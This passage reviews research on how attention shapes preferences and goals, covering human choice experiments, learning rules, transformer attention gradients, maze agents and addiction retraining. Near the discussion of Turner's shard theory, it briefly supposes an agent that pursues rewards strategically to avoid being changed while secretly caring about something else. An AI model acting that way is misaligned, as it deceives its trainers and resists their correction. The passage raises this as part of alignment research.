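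Attention might change what people choose without changing what they value, because it also makes things look brighter or more vivid. *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value* (Pleskac, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment to separate the effect on value from the effect on appearance. The researchers showed 61 people two circles of flickering dots, described as ponds with fish coming to the surface. Half the participants chose a pond to fish in and earned money for the fish they caught. The others judged which pond had more fish on average. Just before the ponds appeared, a red dot flashed for 67 milliseconds on the left, on the right or in the centre. Participants knew that the dot carried no information and that they should ignore it.

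The flash drew people's eyes. Moving it from one side to the other shifted the point at which people were indifferent between the ponds by 11 dots when choosing where to fish, and by 8 dots when judging numbers. The ponds averaged between 110 and 150 dots. The 3-dot difference between the tasks had a 95% interval of 1.3 to 4.7, and it shrank to about 2 dots when the researchers compared 20 pairs of people who were equally good at telling the ponds apart. If the judgement task is a fair baseline, most of the flash's effect was on perception and a smaller part on value. A second study, which controlled how long people saw each pond, also found a larger effect on preferences than on judgements.

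In *Dynamic attribute activation explains gaze biases in choice*, Yang and Bhatia suggest how looking at something could make it seem more valuable. They tracked people's eye movements and asked them to think aloud, and found evidence across three studies that looking at an option brings its attributes to mind. On this account, looking longer at a chocolate bar makes it more appealing because the person thinks of more reasons to want it. The effect should be weaker when there are few such reasons.

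### Looking at something after choosing it

The original model may overestimate the effect of gaze because some looking happens after the decision. Someone who has settled on a snack may look at it before pressing the key. Pleskac and colleagues argue by analogy that if people chose items by reaching for them, their hands would move towards an item just before they chose it, but no one would conclude that reaching had caused the preference.

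*Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, published in eLife in 2026, tests the original model against data from six earlier food-choice studies. The model implies that where people look last predicts their choice better when they like both snacks a lot. In the four datasets that recorded the last look, this link either weakened as the snacks' value rose or did not change reliably with it.

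If looking sways decisions, someone who picks the snack they rated lower has probably looked at it for an unusually long time. The chosen snack should therefore have a larger advantage in looking time in these cases than in ordinary choices. The researchers found no significant difference in any dataset.

They then built an alternative model in which gaze has no effect on the decision, and the eyes move to the chosen snack afterwards. This model reproduces both these results, and also people's tendency to choose the snack they looked at last. It predicts that people will look at the chosen snack even more after pressing the key. Most participants did, when the researchers compared the 200 milliseconds before the key press with the 200 milliseconds after it. When people are asked to pick the snack they want to reject, they look more at the one they like less. The model offers a simple explanation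 for this, because in it the eyes go to whichever snack the person has selected.

However, this alternative does not fit all the data. When people looked back and forth two or three times, a longer first look still made them more likely to choose the snack they had seen first. The alternative model predicts no such connection, because the decision comes later on those trials. It also requires people's eyes to take longer to reach the chosen snack than experiments on monkeys suggest. A hybrid of the two models did better than the original, but still wrongly predicted longer looking for choices that contradict the ratings. One possible defence of the original model is that the ratings are noisy. Some choices that seem to contradict them may then be what the person preferred at the time, which would blur the comparison.

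The experiments that controlled looking times suggest that attention has a real but small effect on choice, and the first-look data suggest that part of it comes early in the decision. Correlations between gaze and choice exaggerate this effect because they also include looks that follow the decision. The eLife researchers suggest this as one reason why a model fitted to free viewing gives a 70% discount while experiments shift choices by only about 2 to 4 points.

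### The timing of moral judgements

In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tried to influence more serious decisions without changing what people looked at. They tracked each person's eyes as the person considered two answers to a moral question. A computer had picked one answer in advance as the target, and it asked for a decision once the person had looked at the target for long enough. People chose the target more often than chance would predict and were unaware of the manipulation.

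In 2018, Newell and Le Pelley found a similar bias in certain perceptual judgements but not in moral ones. They argued that the original result came from discarding some trials. According to *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*, the 2015 analysis left out 16% of trials, in which people never looked at both answers long enough to trigger the prompt. On many of those trials, people looked only at the answer they already preferred.

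The size of any artefact depends on what people would have chosen in the discarded trials. Suppose that the prompt has no effect, so people would choose the target in 50 of 100 trials. If they would have chosen the other answer in all 16 discarded trials, the target gets 50 of the remaining 84 choices, or about 60%. If the discarded trials are evenly split, the figure stays at 50%.

*Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements* reports that the original effect did replicate with an adjusted set of questions, and explains it with a drift diffusion model. In this account, a person leans one way and then the other while deliberating, and the prompt comes when they are leaning towards the target. They might have changed their mind again a second later. *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* compares this to a diner who has given up veal but orders it because the waiter arrives just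 as she is looking at it on the menu.

Even if the effect is real, it is weak evidence about changing goals. The computer selects a moment in the person's deliberation but does not direct their attention, and nothing in this account implies that the person's moral view changes afterwards. Whether the effect passes the conflict test is disputed, and there is no reason to expect it to pass the persistence test.

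### Cue-approach training

Another method, cue-approach training, was introduced in 2014 and aims to change preferences before people make any choices. People learn to respond quickly to certain items without being rewarded for it. Participants first fasted for four hours and bid up to $3 for each of 60 snacks, in an auction designed to make honest bids the best strategy. They then saw a picture of each snack for one second at a time. For about a quarter of the snacks, always the same ones, a tone sounded roughly 750 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and participants had to press a button before the picture vanished. The computer adjusted the delay so that they succeeded about three times in four. They saw every snack equally often, between 8 and 16 times depending on the study.

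Participants then chose between pairs of snacks for which they had bid similar amounts. One snack in each pair had come with the tone, and participants received one of their choices to eat. Across four samples totaling 102 people, they chose the snack that had come with the tone 63% of the time when both snacks were among those they valued more, and 55% of the time when both were among those they valued less.

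The training can also sway choices between snacks that people value differently, though they still usually choose the one they value more. In *Training choices toward low value options*, Zoltak, Holland and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people to choose between a snack they had bid little for and one they had bid more for. People chose the less valued snack 17.2% of the time when neither snack had been paired with the tone, and 23.4% of the time when only the less valued one had. The second rate was not significantly different from the rate when both snacks had been paired with the tone.

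*The Cue-Approach Task as a General Mechanism for Long-Term Non-Reinforced Behavioral Change* describes similar results from ten samples with 255 people, including shifts in preferences for faces, abstract art and pleasant pictures. Preferences for unpleasant pictures did not change. The training seems to strengthen an existing liking rather than create one, which is consistent with its weaker effect on less valued snacks.

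These results pass the conflict test more clearly than the looking-time experiments do, because training ended before people chose. They also pass part of the transfer test, because participants had not seen the snacks in pairs or chosen between them during training. However, the pictures were the same as in training, and the 2014 team left open whether the effect would extend to other pictures of the same snack or to similar snacks.

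The team also repeated the auction to see whether people valued the snacks differently. Bids for the most valued snacks fell overall, as expected for snacks picked for their unusually high first bids, but they fell by about 12 cents less for the cued snacks. This smaller drop could be an effect of choosing rather than training, because people often come to like what they have chosen. In another sample, where people went to the second auction without making choices first, the difference in bids was not significant, but it was also not significantly smaller than in the four main samples combined (p = 0.1). The choices are therefore better evidence of a change than the bids.

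### What the training changes

Training people to press a button for certain snacks evidently changes more than how they respond with their hands. In *Mechanisms of Choice Behavior Shift Using Cue-approach Training*, Bakkour, Leuker and colleagues (2016) gave 25 people the usual training, then had them choose between snacks by looking at one for 750 milliseconds without a break. They chose the cued snack in 63% of the pairs of more valued snacks, the same rate as people who chose by hand.

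Pressing also had no effect without the tone. When 21 people pressed the button for every snack in some blocks of trials and for none in others, they later chose the snacks they had pressed for 48% of the time. The researchers had excluded another 21 people who looked away more when they did not need to press, but including them did not change the pattern. The 2014 team had already found that hearing the tone without pressing was not enough. When people instead pressed for every snack except those with the tone, they showed no preference either way.

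Bakkour and colleagues think the effect depends on people attending to the snack while they wait for the tone, so they removed the wait by playing the tone as soon as the picture appeared. In this version, 25 people chose the cued snack 55% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. The researchers conclude that the effect disappeared, but the evidence for this is weak. Their Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, was about 2.6 to 1 in favour of an effect. The result also did not differ significantly from the 63% in the experiment with eye movements.

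Another possible explanation is that succeeding at a difficult task feels good, and some of this feeling attaches to the snack. Bakkour and colleagues expected that, if this were true, an earlier tone would strengthen the effect, because people would succeed more often. The weaker result counts against this explanation, but perhaps only slightly, since an easy success may be less satisfying. If this explanation is right, the training does rely on reward, but the reward is the person's own good feeling rather than something the experimenter gives them.

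Eye-tracking results conflict. In the 2014 study, people spent more time looking at cued snacks when making their choices, even when they picked the other one. Bakkour and colleagues found the same in the version where people chose with their eyes. Zoltak and colleagues found no such effect. Their participants spent 46% of their looking time on the less valued snack when it alone had come with the tone, and 47% when neither snack had. The more valued snack may have competed for their attention, as value-driven attentional capture would suggest. Salomon and colleagues also found no extra looking at cued items during choice, in an experiment published in 2019. Cue-approach training can clearly change preferences without an external reward, but how much of the change comes from attention is still uncertain.

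### How long the change lasts

The 2014 team invited people back about two months after training. The twenty who returned from the sample with the longest training still chose the cued snack 60% of the time (p = 0.04). The samples with less training showed no lasting effect. The timing of the sessions also matters. In *Spacing of cue-approach training leads to better maintenance of behavioral change*, Bakkour, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2018) found that spreading the training over two consecutive days produced a shift that was still present a month later.

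*Mechanisms of Long-Term Nonexternally Reinforced Preference Change* (Itzkovitch, Oren and colleagues, 2025) followed people for about a year after one session and compared two kinds of cue. One group pressed the button when two asterisks appeared on the picture. The other group saw a number between 21 and 24, and knew they would receive that many shekels from one randomly selected trial. The table shows the odds of choosing the cued snack, where 1 means no preference and 1.25 means choosing it about 56% of the time.

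| Average time since training | Neutral cue: odds (people) | Money cue: odds (people) | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 1.25 (56) | 1.20 (51) | 0.64 |
| 1.5 months | 1.24 (40) | 0.97 (36) | 0.035 |
| 3.5 months | 1.26 (31) | 1.04 (26) | 0.14 |
| 10 months | 1.26 (21) | 1.02 (22) | 0.075 |
| 13 months | 1.35 (15) | 1.01 (18) | 0.067 |

The group with the neutral cue passed the persistence test at every follow-up, though nearly three-quarters of its members had dropped out by the end. The group with the money cue began with a similar preference but had lost it by the first follow-up. Itzkovitch and colleagues had predicted that the effect of the money cue would fade faster. The groups differed significantly only at that first follow-up, and with so few people in the later sessions, the size of the difference is uncertain.

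## How attention decides which features a learner comes to value

Attention may matter most while a learner is still learning what brings reward. If two features always appear together before a reward, the reward alone does not determine which of them the learner will come to value. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly in animals that learn to expect food or a shock, and their best-known answer is a short equation.

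### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the equation in 1972. It gives each feature a value *V*, the amount of reward the learner expects because that feature is present. On each trial, the learner adds up the values of all the features in front of it and compares the total with the reward *R* that arrives. The value of each of those features then changes by

$$\Delta V_i=\beta\,\alpha_i\Big(R-\sum_j V_j\Big).$$

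The difference in brackets is the prediction error. β is the learning rate, and α is the feature's salience, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how readily the learner learns about that feature. Attention can raise a feature's salience, but so can physical properties such as brightness. In *RW1972*, Navarro notes that the model uses the same overall error for every feature and keeps each feature's salience fixed.

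Suppose that a coin always lies in a corner, and that reaching them brings a reward of 1. The coin has a salience of 0.1 and the corner 0.4. With a learning rate of 1 and both values starting at zero, learning goes like this:

| Trial | Prediction error | Value of coin | Value of corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.7 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

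The corner gains four times as much value as the coin on every trial, because the same error updates both and the corner is four times as salient. Learning stops when the two values add to 1. A different learning rate would change how long this takes but not the final split. If the saliences are swapped from the start, the coin ends up at 0.8 and the corner at 0.2, even though the reward is the same. The more salient feature gains most of the value, an effect psychologists call overshadowing.

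The effect of swapping the saliences depends on when it happens. If someone swaps them after the first trial, the remaining 0.5 goes mostly to the coin, and both features finish at 0.5. Swapping them once learning is complete changes nothing, because the rule multiplies salience by an error that is now zero. Random variation in the reward would not change this much, since positive and negative errors roughly cancel out. But if the learner slowly forgot the values, it would have to keep relearning them, and they would drift towards the split that the new saliences imply.

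Now suppose the coin is no longer in the corner. The learner expects 0.2 from the coin and 0.8 from the corner, so it heads for the corner. If only the coin brings a reward from now on, the learner's predictions are wrong again, and it starts learning from the errors. After two visits to each, it values the coin at 0.35 and the corner at 0.29. After ten, it values the coin at 0.72 and the corner at almost nothing.

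If the saliences are swapped just before this stage, ten visits each to the coin and the corner bring the coin's value to nearly 1 but leave the corner's at 0.28. The learner attends less to the corner, so it is slower to learn that the corner no longer brings reward. Directing attention away from an unwanted goal can therefore help preserve that goal.

A learner's history can also override salience. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin described an effect called blocking. An animal that has already learned that a light signals food learns little or nothing about a tone that later accompanies the light. According to the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this happens because the light already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error left to drive learning about the tone. Similarly, a learner that first met the coin by itself, until its value reached 1, would give no value to a corner added later, however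 conspicuous the corner was.

Ralph Miller's comparator hypothesis is another explanation, in which the cues compete at the time of the test. On this account, the animal does learn about the tone, but its response depends on how the tone compares with the light. If Miller is right, a blocked preference may be hidden rather than absent, and could appear later if the stronger cue lost its value.

### Learning what to attend to

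The rule simplifies by treating saliences as fixed, when animals also learn what to attend to. In 1975, Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that they attend more to the features that best predict reward. On his account, blocking occurs because the tone predicts food no better than the light does, so the animal learns to ignore it. In 1980, John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed nearly the opposite, that animals attend most to features whose consequences are still uncertain, because there is little left to learn about a feature that already reliably predicts what follows.

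The two theories suggest different times to steer attention. If Mackintosh is right, the corner's early lead should grow, because the corner predicts more of the reward, attracts more attention and so gains value even faster. A small intervention at the start might then have a large effect, while a later one would have to overcome attention the learner has already built up. If Pearce and Hall are right, attention to both features fades as the reward becomes predictable and returns after a surprise, so the best time to intervene would be just after one.

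Experiments support both theories. To reconcile them, Peter Dayan and colleagues suggested in 2000 that a learner should attend to the most predictive features when choosing and to the most uncertain ones when learning from the result.

*Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments* (Leong, Radulescu and colleagues, 2017) measured attention in 25 people while they learned by trial and error. On each trial, participants chose among three combinations of a face, a landmark and a tool. In each game of 25 trials, the combination containing one particular feature, such as a wrench, had a 75% chance of a reward, and the other two had a 25% chance. Participants had to work out which feature mattered, and by a strict standard they did so in about 11 of 25 games.

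The researchers estimated how much attention each person paid to faces, landmarks and tools, by combining eye tracking with patterns of brain activity. They then compared four models of how people learned. In the most complete one, attention φ affects both the choice and the learning:

$$V=\sum_d \varphi_d\,v_d,\qquad \Delta v_d=\eta\,\varphi_d\,(R-V).$$

Here *d* is one of the three kinds of feature, *v* is the stored value of the feature of that kind, and η is the learning rate. The other models used attention only for choice, only for learning, or for neither. The complete model predicted choices best for 21 of the 25 people, and it also did better on just the games that people failed to learn. By the end of a game, it predicted about 70% of choices, compared with about 33% for guessing.

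Unlike the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this model counts attention twice, once in learning and once in prediction. Suppose the learner gives 20% of its attention to the coin and 80% to the corner. The stored values settle at 0.29 for the coin and 1.18 for the corner, and the corner contributes 94% of the expected reward. If the attention is then swapped, the expected reward drops from 1 to 0.47. This creates a new prediction error, so learning restarts with most of the attention on the coin, and the stored values move to 0.92 for the coin and 1.33 for the corner.

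A late shift of attention therefore leaves a lasting trace in this model. But the corner still has the higher stored value, so the learner would go back to preferring it if attention later became equal. The same shift made before training would have given the coin a stored value of 1.18 and the corner 0.29.

Leong and colleagues also found that learned value influences attention in turn. People attended most to the kind of feature that contained the highest-valued feature on 61% of trials, and on 72% of trials when their attention was strongly focused. They tended to switch their attention after a run of trials without reward. Learned value was a better explanation of where they attended than recent rewards or recent choices, although brain activity alone did not clearly distinguish the effect of value from that of recent reward. This fits Mackintosh's theory, but the task was a poor test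 of Pearce and Hall's, because participants knew that only one kind of feature mattered and the features that produced the most errors were ones they had been told to ignore.

The researchers did not control what people attended to, so the results do not show that attention caused the learning. They did measure attention independently, which is an advantage over inferring it from choices. *Feature-based learning improves adaptability without compromising precision* reports that people's choices alone were not enough to separate how fast they learned about a feature from how much weight they gave it when choosing. *Animal Learning in a Multidimensional Discrimination Task* inferred attention from animals' choices alone and found patterns quite different from those of Leong and colleagues.

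Learned attention can also carry over to features a learner has never seen. *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* examines a task in which people choose between pictures that combine lines and shapes. All the lines and shapes are replaced twice during the task. After the first change, the same kind of feature still determines the right answer, but after the second, the other kind does. Many people find the second change much harder. A model that learns only the values of individual features predicts that both changes will be equally hard, because every feature is new each time. People seem to have learned to attend to lines, for example, and not just to value particular lines, which is some evidence that trained attention can pass the transfer test.

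### Gradients through attention weights

A transformer does not keep a list of features and their values, but a similar calculation governs what an attention head learns. The head's value vectors *v* hold the content that it averages, not a measure of how good something is. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, that is, how the training error would change if the output changed slightly. Because each value vector enters the output multiplied by its attention weight *a*, the chain rule gives

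$$\text{output}=\sum_j a_jv_j\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j}=a_j\,g .$$

A position with a weight of 0.9 receives nine times the learning signal of one with a weight of 0.1. If several later positions read from the same earlier position, their signals add up, each multiplied by its own weight. This closely resembles the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with the attention weight as salience and *g* as the error. It is even closer to Leong's model, because the weight affects both the head's output and what it learns.

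A transformer computes the value vectors for all positions with the same matrix, and attention determines which inputs most influence how training changes that matrix. Lowering one head's attention to a word does not stop the whole network from learning about it, because other heads may attend to the same word and information can also bypass attention through other connections.

Training also changes the attention scores *s*, from which the head computes its weights. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the gradient as

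$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=a_j\Big(b_j-\sum_k a_kb_k\Big),\qquad b_j=g\cdot v_j .$$

The quantity *b* is how much the loss would rise if the head gave that position more weight. Training moves the scores against the gradient, so a position's score goes up if its content would reduce the loss by more than the current average, and down if it would do worse than average.

In the earlier example of a head with three positions, the weights were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the values were 10, 20 and 30, and the output was about 14.2. Suppose a higher output would reduce the loss, with *g* = −1. A training step raises the three values in proportion to their weights, so the first position's value changes most. The scores change in the ratio −2.8 to +1.4 to +1.4. The first position loses attention because its value is below the weighted average of 14.2. The third position's score rises as much as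 the second's, despite its smaller weight, because its value is much further above that average.

*Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (Litman, 2025) proves that this gradient has the same form as a policy-gradient update, the kind that trained the Pong agents. In this sense, a head learns where to attend much as an agent learns how to act. The likeness is only mathematical, though, because an agent tries one action and sees what happens, while a head blends all the positions at once and can calculate exactly how useful each would have been.

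The two gradients can create a feedback loop. When a position's content is useful, the head attends to it more. The extra attention gives that content a larger share of the learning signal, which makes it more useful. This resembles Mackintosh's theory, in which good predictors gain attention and so gain value faster. Both gradients contain the weight *a*, so they are small for a position that receives almost no attention, and that position may be slow to regain it.

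Agarwal and colleagues argue that attention often settles early in training while the values keep changing. Once every position that a head uses is about equally helpful, the gradient for the scores is close to zero, but the gradient for the values stays above zero in size until the error disappears. In one simulation, they trained a single head to predict the next of eight symbols. With a learning rate ten times higher for the values, the head reached the ordinary procedure's final loss in about 430 steps instead of 1,000.

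This simulation is a weak test of the early-settling claim. The researchers did not compare its results with those from raising the learning rate for everything, so some of the gain could come from faster learning overall. Their mathematics also covers only one head, small training steps and a network without many of the usual components. If the claim holds in larger models, attention would be easiest to redirect early in training, and the contents would then keep adapting to wherever it had settled.

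### Goals that depend on an agent's training history

Brown and Young provide the most detailed evidence on how features compete to become an artificial agent's goal. Their maze agents earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The object was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue, and Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black object. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.

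The 276 test pairs came from 24 objects, and the scores for those objects predicted about 90% of the held-out preferences. The 90% figure also covers 190 other agents, most of which trained alongside a second object that had no effect on reward, and it excludes pairs where an agent had no clear preference. Training did not require consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, so the result is good evidence that these agents had stable, if simple, goals.

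Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained to reach a red cross mostly went for crosses of any colour, while an agent trained to reach a red diamond mostly went for red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Red was equally useful for finding the goal in both cases, but it influenced the agent much more when paired with a less salient shape, as we would expect from overshadowing.

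One agent that learned to reach a blue object and then, in the second stage, a red cross still had strong preferences for blue and for the first object's shape. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts this because it only changes the values of features that are present, so it doesn't reduce the value of blue once the blue object is gone.

When the old and new goals shared a feature, the agents showed something like blocking. An agent that learned to pursue another red shape before training on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Some agents' performance did not drop when the goal changed, because they were already pursuing a feature of the new goal, so they had little error left to learn from.

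Brown and Young note that neural networks can also become worse at learning anything new as training goes on. That alone does not explain the pattern, because it should weaken new preferences whether or not the two goals share a feature. Swapping the order of the two stages also had a strong effect only when the goals shared a feature.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young built a model, called latent policy gradients, to predict an agent's preferences from its training alone. It represents the agent with 10 numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters, and simulates how training would change them. A further 57 parameters, the same for all 298 agents, describe how strongly each feature affects learning, how features influence each other, where values start and how fully training succeeds. In a simplified version, where features do not influence each other,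 completing a stage of training changes the value of each of the goal's features by

$$\Delta V_i=\frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}-\sum_jV_j\Big).$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the goal's current value and 1/τ, the level at which training stops raising it. Each feature receives a share of this gap that depends on its strength *s*. The split is the same as in the coin and corner example, with *s*² in place of salience. Brown and Young note the resemblance to the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

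With the fitted parameters and all values starting at zero, training on a red cross gives about 67% of the value to the cross shape and 33% to red. Training on a red diamond gives 56% to red and 44% to the diamond shape. The direction of these splits matches the preferences of the two agents above.

The table compares the model with simpler ones. The error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the agents' actual choices, and zero would be perfect.

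| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.368 |
| Only the last stage of training counts | 0.204 |
| Features do not influence each other | 0.177 |
| The order of the stages does not matter | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Best possible if values simply add up | 0.125 |

An agent's earlier training clearly matters, but the order of the stages adds surprisingly little to the predictions. Blocking depends on order, so it probably has a real but fairly small influence on these agents' preferences overall. However, the researchers acknowledge that the model may not capture the effects of order very well.

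The model generalised to kinds of training it had not been fitted to. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for random guessing. Overall, it identified the preferred object in 79% to 88% of clear cases, depending on how they treated episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

None of this shows directly that attention changes goals, since Brown and Young did not manipulate attention. They inferred each feature's strength afterwards from the agents' preferences, and that strength could reflect the network's design, how the shapes looked at low resolution, or how clearly each colour stood out from the background. A direct test would keep the goal object and the reward the same, make the agents rely more on colour during training, and then check whether they preferred red objects to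 crosses.

### Which computations reward strengthens

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, rather than simply specifying what the agent should want. What the agent ends up valuing depends on which computations those were. Turner calls the resulting influences on its decisions "shards", each active only in some situations.

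Turner imagines training a robot to care about diamonds. The robot already has a concept of diamonds from earlier training, and it receives a reward when it approaches one. If it recognised the diamond at that moment, training may strengthen a rule like "if there is a diamond, move towards it". But training could also strengthen "move towards shiny objects". Turner would prevent this by replacing the diamond with other objects and penalising the robot for approaching them. Once the robot is interested in diamonds, later rewards should keep strengthening that interest, as long as a diamond is present whenever the robot is rewarded. Turner expects this to give other motives little chance to take over.

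Attention fits into this account because it affects which computations are active when the reward arrives. Brown and Young's results are partly consistent with the account. Their agents' early preferences lasted, and when one feature already predicted the reward, the agents learned less about others. But when the two goals had nothing in common, the agents also formed completely new preferences alongside the old ones. An established motive seems to limit the learning of other motives only while acting on it continues to earn the reward. If acting on another motive earned even slightly more, the agent would still have an error to learn from.

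In an ordinary network layer, the gradient for a connection depends on how active the first unit was and on the error signal at the second. A unit can therefore gain influence from reward just by being active, even if it played no part in the decision. If an agent is rewarded for running to the corner while it can see a coin, the reward may also strengthen its response to the coin. This could make steering attention more effective, since getting the agent to notice something might be enough for it to start learning to value that thing. But it also makes the outcome harder to control, because the agent will notice many other things at the same time.

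Another problem is that Turner's safeguard against shiny objects is to add situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different rewards. This is already a known remedy for goal misgeneralisation, and it does not depend on attention. Turner also presents his account as speculative. He leaves open how to ensure that the right concept forms, becomes a motive, and survives as the agent's understanding of the world changes.

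Quintin Pope, who has worked on the same theory, discussed it with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. Filan pointed out that people often think of doing something because it is easy or familiar, not because they value it, and asked how to tell the difference. Pope answered that people endorse some of their tendencies on reflection, and that other people encourage some more than others. This criterion is harder to apply to a simple agent, which does not reflect on its tendencies. A behavioural test can partly replace it by checking whether the agent still pursues an object when reaching it takes a new route or more effort.

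Pope also doubted that any method could give an AI system an arbitrary goal. If he is right, steering attention could only strengthen goals that a system's existing concepts and training already make likely. Turner's proposal also has to work early, because an agent that understood how its training worked could approach diamonds just to earn the reward and avoid being changed, while still caring about something else. Training would then strengthen that strategy, and directing the agent's attention to diamonds would not necessarily make it value them.

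## How attention is retrained in addiction

People with addictions have strong, long-standing preferences, and clinicians who retrain their attention do not change how rewarding the drug is. The training targets attentional bias, a tendency to notice drug cues such as bottles or cigarettes more than other things, or to keep looking at them. Heitmann, Bennik and colleagues (2018) explain why this seemed worth trying in *The effectiveness of attentional bias modification for substance use disorder symptoms*. About half of treated patients relapse within a year. The usual therapies work mainly on deliberate decisions and seem to do little about attentional bias. A computer exercise that reduced the bias would also be easy to add to other treatment.

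### "Wanting" and craving

Much of the interest comes from a theory of addiction that Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 1993. It separates liking a drug, the pleasure of taking it, from "wanting" it, a motivational pull they call incentive salience. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the animal experiments that led them to this distinction. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions involved in reward stopped eating and drinking voluntarily, but still showed the usual facial signs of pleasure when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more, with no sign that they liked it more.

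According to the theory, repeated drug use makes this system over-responsive in vulnerable people. Drug cues then set off bursts of "wanting", even if the drug is no more pleasant than before. The change can last for months or years after someone stops taking the drug, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal is over.

"Wanting" in this sense differs from having a goal. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* contrasts it with cognitive wanting, which depends on memories and on what a person expects an action to achieve. The two usually occur together, but a person can have one without the other. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for a salt solution. They insisted that both were placebos, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often. Similarly, a patient may sincerely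 intend to stop drinking and still feel drawn to a bottle. Successful retraining would weaken this competing motive without giving the patient a new goal.

In this theory, drug cues grab attention because people "want" the drug. Retraining attention can reduce craving only if attention also affects craving. *Effectiveness of attentional bias modification training as add-on to regular treatment* (Heitmann, van Hemel-Ruiter and colleagues, 2021) describes a possible cycle in which noticing a cue increases craving, and craving draws more attention to cues.

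Experimental evidence supports the second half of this cycle. *Priming of conflicting motivational orientations in heavy drinkers* cites studies in which bad moods, alcohol cues and alcohol itself, all of which increase craving, also increased attentional bias. In three experiments in *Attentional capture by alcohol-related stimuli may be activated involuntarily by top-down search goals*, irrelevant pictures of alcohol distracted drinkers who were searching for alcohol, but not those who were searching for something else. If the bias depends on what people are looking for, it may be a symptom of wanting to drink, and training could remove the bias without affecting the desire.

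### How strong the link is

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Relationship Between Attentional Bias and Subjective Craving* (Field, Munafò and Franken, 2009) pooled 68 data sets and found a correlation of 0.19 between attentional bias and craving. The correlation was larger when researchers measured attention directly, through eye movements or brain activity, and when craving was strong. A later update with 140 effects, *A meta-analytic investigation of the relationship between attentional bias and subjective craving*, found a correlation of 0.15, or between 0.08 and 0.14 after various corrections for publication bias. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.15 means that someone with above-average bias has about a 55% chance of above-average craving.

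A cycle with two links this weak would barely reinforce itself. If each link passed on 15% of a change, a full cycle would return only about 2% of it. The true links could be stronger, because measurement error lowers correlations, or weaker, because a shared cause would raise them.

Craving seems to predict drug use. Robinson and Berridge cite a meta-analysis in which a one-unit increase in measures of craving and responses to cues more than doubled the odds of later drug use or relapse, though a correction for missing studies reduced the odds ratio to 1.31. The evidence that attentional bias itself predicts relapse is less consistent. *Does attentional bias predict relapse in addiction?* (Topbaş, Albayrak and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 studies that followed people over time. The results conflicted, but the larger studies found an association. A small effect would produce this pattern,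 because small studies tend to miss small effects. Even a reliable association wouldn't show that attentional bias causes relapse, because a sensitised dopamine system could cause both.

Timing may also explain some of the conflict. *Visual Attention to Alcohol Cues and Responsible Drinking Statements Within Alcohol Advertisements* describes a model in which attentional bias rises and falls with a person's current motivation and affects drinking in the short term but not the long term. If this is right, a single measurement in a clinic would be a poor predictor of relapse months later, and training would have to work at the moment someone is tempted.

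### Turning a measurement into a training

Researchers usually measure attentional bias with the visual probe task, also called the dot-probe task. In a typical trial, a cross appears in the middle of the screen for half a second. Two pictures, such as a bottle of beer and a bottle of water, then appear side by side for another half-second. When they vanish, a small arrow appears where one of them was, and the participant presses a key to report whether it points up or down.

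People respond faster to something that appears where they are already attending. The arrow replaces each kind of picture equally often, so the bias score is the average response time when it replaces the neutral picture minus the average when it replaces the alcohol picture. Someone who averages 550 milliseconds for neutral pictures and 540 for alcohol pictures has a bias of 10 milliseconds towards alcohol.

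To train people away from alcohol, attentional bias modification (ABM) always puts the arrow where the neutral picture was. Participants are not told this, but they can respond faster if they attend to the neutral picture, and hundreds of repetitions are meant to make this a habit. Always putting the arrow where the alcohol picture was trains the opposite habit. A control group can do the ordinary task, with the arrow split evenly between the two positions, so that everyone sees the same pictures equally often. Some programs make a few exceptions, and in the studies that Heitmann and colleagues reviewed in 2018, the arrow replaced the neutral picture on 80% to 100% of training trials.

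How long the pictures stay on the screen also matters. Zhang, Fung and Smith (2019), in *Variations in the Visual Probe Paradigms for Attention Bias Modification*, explain that short presentations, often 200 milliseconds, measure the first shift of attention, while longer ones let later stages play a part. They found that the tasks used with opioid users varied widely, including in the number of trials, which ranged from 64 to 512.

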